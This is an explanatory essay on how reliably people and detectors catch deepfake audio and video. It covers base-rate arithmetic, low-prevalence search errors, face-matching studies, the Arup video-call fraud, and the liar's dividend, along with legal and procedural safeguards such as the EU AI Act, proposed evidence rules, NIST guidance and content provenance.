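Better software reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zong and colleagues measured how often the detector C-MIND flagged real and fake clips when the fakes came from a familiar forgery program. At those rates, if 0.1% of clips were fake, C-MIND would flag about 900 real clips for every 94 fakes, so about nine in ten flags would still be wrong.

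Even after a second review, most flags would be wrong. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checked all of the first reviewer's flags and made independent mistakes, 76 fakes and 1,209 real clips would remain flagged, so about 6% of the flags would be right. In practice, the mistakes would not be independent, because a real clip with odd lighting or a lagging soundtrack is likely to seem wrong to both reviewers.

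The first reviewer could also demand stronger evidence before flagging anything. If she cut her false-alarm rate to 1% with the same sensitivity, the bell-curve formulas predict that she would catch only 51 of the 100 fakes, and 95% of her flags would still be wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, she would catch about 23.

Prevalence depends heavily on which clips reach the reviewer. Hany Farid, a digital-forensics researcher at Berkeley and Barrington's adviser, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. That is a rough guess covering all kinds of content, and the share among a bank's video calls is surely far lower. Fact-checkers mostly see clips that someone already doubts, so their share falls somewhere in between. Knowing a clip's source also changes which row of the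 table applies. If one in five sensational clips from anonymous accounts were fake, the first reviewer's flag on such a clip would be right 66% of the time.

People tend to start ignoring alarms that are usually wrong. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid says the hardest part of detecting deepfakes on video calls is keeping false alarms low. He compares software that keeps flagging real people as fake to car alarms on the street.

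### Missing what rarely appears

The arithmetic depends on a reviewer's hit rate staying the same however rare fakes are. Experiments on visual search suggest that this rate may fall as fakes become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

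Other researchers replied that people had fallen into the habit of answering "no" and were pressing the key too soon. When participants could take back their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe gave participants the same chance in a harder search through simulated baggage, participants still missed many of the rare targets.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared about half the time with one in which they appeared 1 to 30% of the time, mostly 2 to 5%. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent" (their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell whether a target was present (sensitivity) did not change reliably. The effect was not significantly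 different for professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could get the data they needed for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

Whether reviewers of suspect media would shift in the same way may depend on whether they learn the right answers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants got feedback after every trial, presumably because repeatedly being told "correct, nothing there" teaches people that targets are rare. They also describe a study by Papesh and colleagues in which people matched unfamiliar faces, a task closer to judging a suspect video than searching for tools is. Rarity made participants miss mismatches more often, but only if they got feedback.

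Without feedback, rarity can instead make people report the rare thing too often. When Levari and colleagues had people sort dots into blue and purple, people started calling some purple dots blue as blue dots became rarer. A moderator who seldom sees a real forgery and never learns which verdicts were right might likewise start to treat ordinary compression faults as signs of forgery. Reviewers who have their verdicts checked against the original footage seem more likely to become too trusting. The experiments by Groh and colleagues can't settle the question because the share of fabricated speeches never fell below 20%.

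A type of forgery can be rare even where fakes are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in a mobile game where players screen luggage for 78 forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see. Still, a reviewer who sees face swaps every day could well miss the first clip she gets in which only one word has been changed.

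Rare targets also cause misses in real work. In an experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, researchers mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work (WBUR, 2011). The radiologists knew about the experiment, but not which scans belonged to it. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Jeremy Wolfe, who helped run the study, warned against taking the 30% as a measure of the radiologists' ability and said the important result is the difference between the two rates. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because a test session also lacks the interruptions of a clinic.

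Attempts to prevent these misses have had little success, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect "particularly stubborn". *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only method that raised detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the long stretches of rare ones. It also raised false alarms, so it worked mostly by undoing the shift in criterion. Evidence on slower answers conflicts, since Caruso and colleagues cite a study in which a forced delay did reduce the shift.

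### Tired and wandering attention

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation for the misses. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, measured how often their minds wandered, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that sensitivity stays the same. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips when she is paying attention. If she stops paying attention for a third of the clips and lets all of those through, her hit rate drops to 60% and her false-alarm rate to 6.7%. Her measured d' would fall from 2.56 to 1.75, and a drop like that should show up in the pooled results if lapses were the main cause everywhere. Lapses and the belief that fakes are rare probably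 both contribute, in proportions that depend on how dull the task is. Shorter shifts might fix the lapses but would not change the belief.

Research on face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, gives more direct evidence of fatigue. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites two studies in which people became considerably worse at recognising mismatches over one long session, and others in which time pressure had the same effect. Since impostors produce mismatches, tired or hurried checkers miss more impostors. None of this research used forged videos. Watching them may be more tiring, because viewers have to follow the sound, the lips and the meaning together, or less tiring, because a talking person is more interesting than a pair of passport photographs.

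### Passport officers and face specialists

Passport officers are the closest equivalent to professional deepfake reviewers that psychologists have studied in detail. They judge by eye whether a traveller is the passport's rightful holder, impostors are rare, and impostors choose documents that suit them. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018) notes that modern passports are difficult to alter, so someone who wants to cross a border illegally may use another person's. It adds that automatic border gates still have human supervisors, who can overrule the gates' decisions.

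In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues tested Australian officers who issue passports. When the officers compared a photograph with a person standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In further tests, they were no better than students or the general public. Some officers were very accurate and others did poorly, but neither years of service nor training explained the difference.

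In a follow-up experiment, passport officers still made many errors when they used face-recognition software. The software searches a database and lists people who resemble a passport applicant, and an officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), untrained students got more than half of these decisions wrong, and officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better. The software had already picked out the most similar faces, so people had only the hard cases left to decide. Human reviewers who see only the clips that a detector is unsure about would also be left with the hard cases.

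Perhaps the officers' long practice did not help because they rarely find out when they have let an impostor through. In the same 2015 study, a group of facial examiners, who receive extensive training in comparing faces, outperformed both the students and the passport officers by about 20 percentage points.

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) compared several groups on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. On AUC, where guessing scores 0.5, the typical forensic facial examiner scored 0.93, the typical super-recogniser 0.83 and the typical student 0.68, though some students beat some examiners. Examiners could take weeks over the test and use their normal tools, so part of their lead may come from time and method.

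These results suggest that employers should choose reviewers by testing them rather than by seniority, and should give them time. The results can't be used to estimate how often reviewers would catch forged video. An expert at comparing real faces has no obvious advantage in detecting an audio splice, because the face is genuine. Gray and colleagues also found that even trained super-recognisers often missed generated portraits.

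### A video call and an expert's doubts

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues, and his doubts faded. He made 15 transfers totalling 200 million Hong Kong dollars, about 25 million US dollars, and learned of the fraud only when he checked with head office. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had used publicly available footage to fake the other participants.

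The employee's first judgment, based on the message alone, was right. Looking and listening made him less suspicious, because he took familiar faces as proof of who was asking. A written request for a secret payment would have been easier to refuse. We can't tell from this case how good the forgery was, or what share of employees would have believed it.

Farid describes a similar attack in his *Scientific American* interview. A lawyer he was working with got a call about a sensitive case from Farid's number, in Farid's voice. The lawyer grew suspicious and called back to ask whether it had really been Farid, which settled the question when listening more closely could not have.

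By July 2026, Farid no longer trusted his own eyes to verify images or video, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) adds that deepfakes can now evade tools he created. In January, he said in Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026) that people in his laboratory's tests were at chance with still images and only slightly better with video. He expected the advantage with video to disappear within six months.

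Farid is a leading expert, so his doubts about his own eyesight are good evidence that experience does not protect against the best current forgeries, but they are not a measurement. He is also more pessimistic about video than the results of Pasternak and colleagues, who used older forgery software, would suggest. As chief science officer of GetReal Security, which sells detection software for video calls, he has a commercial interest in people distrusting their eyes. In court, he relies on specific evidence rather than an overall impression. He told *Scientific American* that he names the traces he looked for and shows the judge and jury that he found them.

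### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Growing doubt also helps people who want to disown a genuine recording. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. As the public learns that anyone can fake a video, a politician caught on camera can more plausibly claim the footage is fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician or saw it on video, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. Among participants who had read about the scandal, politicians who made this claim kept more support than those who did not respond. The claim had little effect on participants who had seen the video.

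That is reassuring about video, but the experiments predate generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2. A denial might work better now that viewers have seen convincing fakes themselves. Players in Müller and Choong's voice game increasingly rejected real recordings, which is weak evidence for this.

Warnings about deepfakes can add to this doubt. In two experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), people who had read one were more likely to disbelieve real political videos and no better at identifying manipulated ones. The experiments measured ordinary viewers' beliefs, and a professional who can trace the original footage should be less affected.

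Reviewer error also helps people who want to discredit a genuine recording. By consulting several experts and quoting only one who calls the recording fake, they can often find honest support for a false denial. With a false-alarm rate of 11%, the chance that at least one of ten independent reviewers will call a genuine clip fake is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or 69%. Reviewers tend to be misled by the same clips, so the real figure would be lower for most recordings and higher for a few odd-looking ones.

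### Why incident reports cannot give a detection rate

Fraud cases and fact checks are the most vivid evidence about real forgeries, but counting them can't show how often people detect fakes. A detection rate requires both the number of fakes people caught and the number they encountered, and reports leave out an unknown part of each. A forgery that fools everyone goes unreported, and a clerk who hangs up on a fake caller may not think the call worth reporting.

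In an invented example, fraudsters make 1,000 fake video calls to companies, and employees refuse 900 of them. The companies report half of the 100 successful frauds, because money is missing, but only 2% of the refused calls. The records then contain 50 successful frauds and 18 refusals, so employees appear to detect 26% of fake calls when they actually detect 90%.

Fact-checkers' archives, by contrast, overstate how often fakes are detected. The sites that exposed the forged clips of Macron and Trump published those cases because they had identified them as fakes, so a count of their articles would put detection close to 100%. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If reports of fake calls double in a year, the number of calls may have doubled, or it may be unchanged and a new rule may require staff to report them.

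Border control has the same problem, despite its long records. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017) notes that the true number of impostors at the British border is unknown, and *Matching Faces Against the Clock* says researchers have therefore relied on laboratory studies. In those studies, people are wrong 10 to 20% of the time, even with good photographs taken on the same day.

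Measuring detection at work requires planting fakes and keeping a list of them, as the researchers did with the mammograms. In 2015, American government testers similarly tried to smuggle forbidden items past airport screeners, who missed about 95% of them. The testers knew the procedures and were trying to beat them, so the figure reflects how screeners performed against skilled attackers. A bank could stage fake calls to test its staff, but it would also have to count how many genuine customers the staff turned away.

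## Rules and procedures that rely on a person's eyes and ears

Many laws and office procedures have someone look at a recording, or listen to it, before anyone acts on it. This kind of check can work only under four conditions:

1. The forgery contains a mismatch between sound and picture, or some other flaw.
2. The flaw is large enough for a person to perceive.
3. The reviewer is paying attention to it when it appears.
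4. The organisation can afford the reviewer's false alarms.

Apart from lucky guesses, the hit rate is a product of three shares:

hit rate = forgeries with a flaw × flaws that people can perceive × perceptible flaws that the reviewer attends to

In a hypothetical case where these are 90%, 60% and 50%, the reviewer catches 27% of forgeries. Perfect attention would raise that only to 54%.

| Forgery | Does a mismatch exist? | Can people perceive it? | Do reviewers attend to it? |
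|---|---|---|---|
| Audio splice | yes, if the mouth is in view and the new words look different | usually | often not |
| Lip-sync deepfake | usually a small one | often not | rarely, if only one word is new |
| Fully generated clip | not necessarily | depends on the error | depends on the error |

If an audio splice goes unnoticed, the most likely reason is that nobody was watching the speaker's mouth. The observers in the study by Zong and colleagues caught most splices, but they had been asked to judge whether the clips were authentic. Lip-sync deepfakes usually leave a mismatch too small to notice, and the same observers missed most of them. A fully generated clip may contain no mismatch at all. Current generators still make mistakes, but a reviewer can't count on finding one.

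Whether false alarms are acceptable depends less on the type of forgery than on how rare forgeries are and what happens after a flag. When forgeries are rare, most flags are wrong. A bank can accept that if each flag leads to a two-minute phone call, but not if each one freezes a customer's account.

### Forgers can look first

A forger can watch each clip before sending it, discard any that look wrong and generate another. Reviewers then see only clips that have already passed a human check.

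Suppose half of a program's clips have obvious flaws, which a viewer catches 90% of the time, and the other half have subtle flaws, which a viewer catches 20% of the time. Suppose also that the forger is just as observant as the reviewer and has a new chance of noticing a flaw each time he looks.

| Times the forger checks each clip | Obvious flaws among clips sent | Reviewer's hit rate | Clips generated for each one sent |
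|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% | 1 |
| Once | 11% | 28% | 2.2 |
| Twice | 1.5% | 21% | 3.1 |

One look by the forger halves the reviewer's hit rate, even though her skill is unchanged. He needs little more than one extra clip to do this.

The effect may be weaker in practice. Pasternak and colleagues also discarded clips with visible faults, but their hearing participants still caught most of the remaining fakes, evidently noticing things that the researchers had missed or tolerated. However, the researchers were comparing particular programs, whereas a fraudster whose program keeps producing bad clips can switch to a better one.

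Forgers have less control on a live call, because they can rehearse but can't take back a glitch. They can test a recording beforehand with any public detector. An organisation can keep its own detector private, but it can't stop forgers from testing their work on human viewers.

Some fakes are crude enough for a judge to notice. In a California housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski recognised a video exhibit as a deepfake after noticing the witness's monotone voice, fuzzy face and repetitive twitches, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*. Looking and listening for flaws is worthwhile in cases like this, but a judge who has caught only crude fakes may overestimate how many fakes she would catch.

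### The European AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, so Article 14 would probably apply to a deepfake detector in a criminal investigation. It would not apply to most detectors that social media companies use.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to spot malfunctions and override the output. They must also remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

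The drafters evidently expected awareness to help, but experiments on deepfake warnings give little support for this. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, oversight also relies on a person with enough training and authority to understand when something might be off. A more basic difficulty is that an overseer who could see that a detector had wrongly cleared a lip-sync deepfake would have little need for the detector. However, Article 14 does not limit overseers to looking and listening, and an overseer who traces the original footage can catch errors that no viewer would see.

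*Article 14*, as reproduced on euaiact.com, has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by comparing their face, for example, with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. A bank's selfie check falls outside the rule because it only confirms that customers are who they say they are.

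A second checker helps more when the two people make different mistakes. In a test by White and colleagues, passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone else. If two such officers made errors independently, both would accept only about 2%. But identification software selects the most similar faces, which are the hardest to reject. If each checker accepted half of these wrong matches, both would accept a quarter if their errors were independent, and more if the same look-alikes fooled them both.

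The requirement to check separately matters because a checker who knows what a colleague decided may simply agree. The Act's recital 73 says the two may include the person operating the system, according to Mishcon de Reya, and that person has already seen the software's answer. A second person also adds little protection against a forged picture, because both checkers see the same forgery.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

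Article 50, on labelling, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for satire and art.

Unlike the machine-readable mark, the disclosure duty depends in one respect on human perception, because the Act defines a deepfake partly as content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This is a reasonable use of human perception, since people can judge how something looks to them.

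The obvious weakness of labelling is that a fraudster will not label his forgery and can choose software that adds no mark. In an August 2026 Techdirt post filed under *deepfakes*, Mike Masnick objects that marking most burdens people who use AI properly. He is writing mainly about marks in text, and his claim that the threat "never really materialized" is hard to reconcile with frauds like the one at Arup. But he is right that the people who comply are mainly those who use AI properly. The absence of a label is therefore almost no evidence that something is real, although a label is good evidence that it is artificial.

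### Witnesses who know the voice

American federal courts admit a recording under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party offering it claims. One way to provide that evidence is to call a witness who recognises the voice. *Understanding Evidence* (2018), in its chapter on recordings, quotes the rule as covering a voice "heard firsthand or through mechanical or electronic transmission or recording".

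A witness who identifies a voice in court need not know it well. In a drug case summarised in Justia's *United States v. Ortiz* (2015), a probation officer identified the defendant on wiretapped calls that were mostly in Spanish. The officer did not speak Spanish and had only heard the man speak English. The appeals court found that the officer had "substantially more than the minimal familiarity" the rule requires, and left any doubts for the jury to weigh. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, *United States v. Ortiz* (2015), the defence also complained that, before the officer listened to the calls, the prosecutor had implied that Ortiz's voice was on them. The court did not rule on this because the defence had not raised it at trial.

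The rule dates from a time when a voice that sounded like someone usually belonged to that person or an impersonator. A cloned voice is made to sound like a particular person, so a witness who truthfully says "that's his voice" may be describing a clone. Familiarity helps, but in the experiments by Groh and colleagues, Americans still missed 28% of deepfakes in which a synthetic voice spoke as Trump or Biden. If a forger has changed only one word, a witness can correctly identify the voice in nearly all of the recording and still be unable to vouch for the sentence containing that word.

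Delfino (2025), a law professor who proposed a change to the rule, argued that witnesses and metadata may fail to reveal AI manipulation. The committee responsible for the evidence rules has since drafted an addition, Rule 901(c). Its chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a procedure with two steps:

1. The party challenging a recording must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of it.
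2. The party offering it must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

According to the drafters' note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough for the second step, because the witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. The old assumption is therefore dropped only after a successful challenge. Until then, it is still enough for a witness to recognize the voice. A challenger who has only the other side's copy of a good forgery may struggle to pass the first step. But if a sworn denial is enough to pass it, that step will stop few false challenges.

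The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge, including odd metadata, gaps in the record of who held the file, a missing original, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that at most two of the eight describe anything a person could see or hear in the recording, such as poor synchronisation.

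The draft is far from becoming law. In May 2026 the committee decided that no change to Rule 901 was warranted for now, but planned to keep the text ready in case it was needed. The committee discussed deepfakes again on 15 October, when Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told it that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media, according to Brinsa. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules. The only evidence rules open for public comment are 104 and 902, with comments due by 15 February 2027, according to US Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

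A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers output that everyone agrees came from AI, so it could apply to a detector's score. A party offering such a score without an expert would have to show that the method is reliable. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. This matters for detectors because one that scores 93% on a standard collection can be close to guessing on home videos. The committee has postponed this proposal too.

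Its main reason for waiting on deepfakes is that courts have seen few. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents said that someone had challenged a recording or photograph before them as a deepfake. The survey counted only challenges, so it would miss any forgery that nobody suspected. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction. Brinsa stresses that nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

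Legal experience does not seem to make people better at telling genuine material from synthetic. A study by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), had 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classify 28 images, videos, sound clips and texts. Overall, they did slightly worse than chance. They too often accepted synthetic sound as genuine and dismissed genuine videos as fake. With so few items, a few odd-looking originals could have pushed the average below chance. The finding that legal training gave no advantage depends less on how hard the items were.

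Some scholars think existing rules are adequate. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford has argued since 2020 that courts already have the tools they need, according to Starling Lab (2026). Her argument is strongest when a challenge leads to cross-examination and a search for the original file. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar guidance, which tells judges to decide claims of fakery on the rest of the evidence. In one Ontario case, a court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. This approach protects genuine recordings from false claims of fakery (the liar's dividend), but it does nothing about a forgery that no one challenges.

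### Identity checks over video

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance for organisations that verify people's identities remotely. The current version, *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, lists a live video session as one permitted method. In the session, a "proofing agent" compares the applicant's face with the portrait on an identity document. *Digital Identity Guidelines* describes proofing agents as trained to attend such sessions and make "limited, risk-based decisions".

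Comparing the face on a video call with the portrait on an identity document is useful only if the face belongs to someone in front of a camera. A fraudster with a stolen driving licence can instead feed the call a deepfake of the licence's owner, which NIST calls an injection attack. A better deepfake matches the portrait more closely, so an agent who compares the two carefully becomes more confident that the caller is the licence's owner.

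NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists only technical defences against injection, rather than relying on the agent to notice it. They include authenticating the camera, protecting the connection, analysing the incoming video for signs of forgery, and testing whether a live person is present. For social engineering, NIST does recommend training people to recognise coercion or distress, specifically the "trusted referees" who help applicants who cannot complete the normal process. This division seems sensible because people have experience of recognising fear in others, whereas an injected video may look entirely normal.

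### Human ratings as the standard for a test

Engineers also rely on eyes and ears when they ask people to rate the output of an audio-video generator. If the aim is an enjoyable film, a flaw that no viewer notices hardly matters, but the ratings are less useful as evidence that sound and picture match. The raters in *Omni-Judge* could tell that synchronisation was worse than picture quality. Once ratings reach the top of the scale, though, they can't show whether the errors are gone or just too small for people to notice.

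Developers who improve a generator until raters stop complaining are doing what a forger does when he previews his clips, but on a much larger scale. They remove the visible errors first, so the ones that remain are errors that software may detect but reviewers will not.

The damage is greater if a test of detectors treats people's verdicts as the correct answers. Suppose the test clips are half genuine and half lip-sync deepfakes, and are labeled by raters like those in the study by Zong and colleagues, who called 36% of the deepfakes and 8.4% of the genuine clips fake. A perfect detector would agree with these raters on 36% of the deepfakes and 91.6% of the genuine clips, for a score of about 64%. A detector that copied every human mistake would score 100%, so an engineer choosing by score would pick the worse detector.

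Researchers can avoid this by making the fakes themselves and keeping a record, as most of the detection studies did. Collections of forgeries from the internet are harder to label, because fact-checkers can only add the fakes they find, and the most convincing ones may be included as genuine. Human labels are even less suitable for teaching a detector where an edit is, because viewers can hardly ever locate a one-word edit and would give mostly wrong answers.

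When software and raters disagree, the software is therefore not necessarily wrong. SyncNet harshly scored small edits that people hardly minded. This is a fault when judging a dubbed film, but it might be useful to an investigator looking for an edited word.

### Ways to organise a review

An organisation that receives suspect recordings can arrange its checks in several ways.

| Design | What it depends on | Main weakness |
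|---|---|---|
| One person alone | a flaw that the person notices | good forgeries may not have one |
| Detector first, person on flagged clips | a detector that works on this kind of clip | the person may clear fakes that the detector caught |
| Independent judgments, combined afterwards | judges who make different mistakes | everyone may miss the same flaw |
| Call-back on a known number | a speaker who is reachable and honest | no use for most public or old recordings |
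| Signed provenance record | a record that survives from the camera to the viewer | most recordings have none |

When a detector screens every clip and a person examines only the ones it flags, the person can remove flags but not add any. If a clip counts as fake only when both agree, and their mistakes are independent, the hit rates multiply. C-MIND caught 94% of lip-sync deepfakes from a familiar program and the observers caught 36%, so together they would catch about 34%. False alarms would fall from 0.9% to less than 0.1%, but the person would also reject nearly two thirds of the detector's correct flags.

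For audio splices, the same arrangement would catch about 84%, so the loss depends on how well people can notice the flaw. The organisation can avoid most of this loss by having reviewers trace flagged clips to their source instead of only watching them again. Tracing adds new evidence, rather than repeating a test that the detector does better. The organisation should also trace a random sample of unflagged clips, because otherwise it won't learn what the detector misses.

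Combining the judgments of people and software lets each correct the other's mistakes, as long as they judge the clip before seeing one another's answers. This worked well for face swaps in home videos but badly for one-word edits. It also requires several people to review each clip, which a newsroom might accept for an important story but a platform could not do for every upload.

In a call-back, an employee who gets a video call asking for money hangs up and rings the supposed sender on a number the company already had on file. This works even against a perfect deepfake, because the employee doesn't have to judge whether the video is real. NIST recommends related measures, such as sending confirmation codes through a separate channel and a notice to an address the organisation has already validated.

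An employee who calls back to check a suspicious message needs a number from another source, because the one in the message may lead back to the fraudster. A thief who has taken over the real person's phone number can still defeat the check, and so can a dishonest colleague. Call-backs are less useful for public recordings. If a politician's office denies that the politician made an embarrassing remark, it may be telling the truth or exploiting the liar's dividend by dismissing a real recording as fake, so an editor also needs other witnesses or footage.

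Provenance records are an attempt to attach a recording's history to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A camera or editing program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the recording. Any change to those contents produces a different hash.
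2. It puts the hash in a record with other information, such as the device or the edits made.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key.
4. A viewer's software uses a matching public key to check the signature, then recalculates the hash and compares the two.

If someone replaces one word after signing, the hashes no longer match, even though no viewer could hear the edit. But a valid signature proves only who signed the record and that nobody has changed the contents since. If a camera that signs its recordings films a screen playing a deepfake, the result will have a valid signature. Websites may also strip the record when they process an upload, and older recordings never had one. If reviewers treat a missing record as suspicious, they will wrongly suspect most genuine footage.

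Watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content itself, may survive copying better. Brinsa reports that at the October meeting, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said each company runs its own watermarking system and there is no universal way to verify content. She expects these systems to improve but never to become completely reliable. Brinsa is also concerned that whoever holds a file's history may end up deciding which recordings others can prove are authentic.

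All these designs still need people, but mostly for questions that they can't answer from the recording alone. A person can find out who sent it, whether another camera filmed the event, and who would benefit from a fake. Someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on whether a mistake would delay a payment or send a person to prison. In court, lawyers can cross-examine a reviewer about these decisions, which they can't do with a detector.

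When reviewers judge context, checking whether the speaker was in the room that day is more reliable than guessing whether the words sound plausible. A skilled forger writes something the audience is ready to believe, and real politicians say surprising things. In the experiments by Groh and colleagues, people who read only transcripts did little better than guessing, or worse.

The order of the checks may matter too. The Arup employee doubted the request until he saw familiar faces on the call. A company could require staff to decide, based on the request alone and before they join any video call, whether a payment needs a call-back. It could also forbid them from dropping that requirement because of what they then see or hear.
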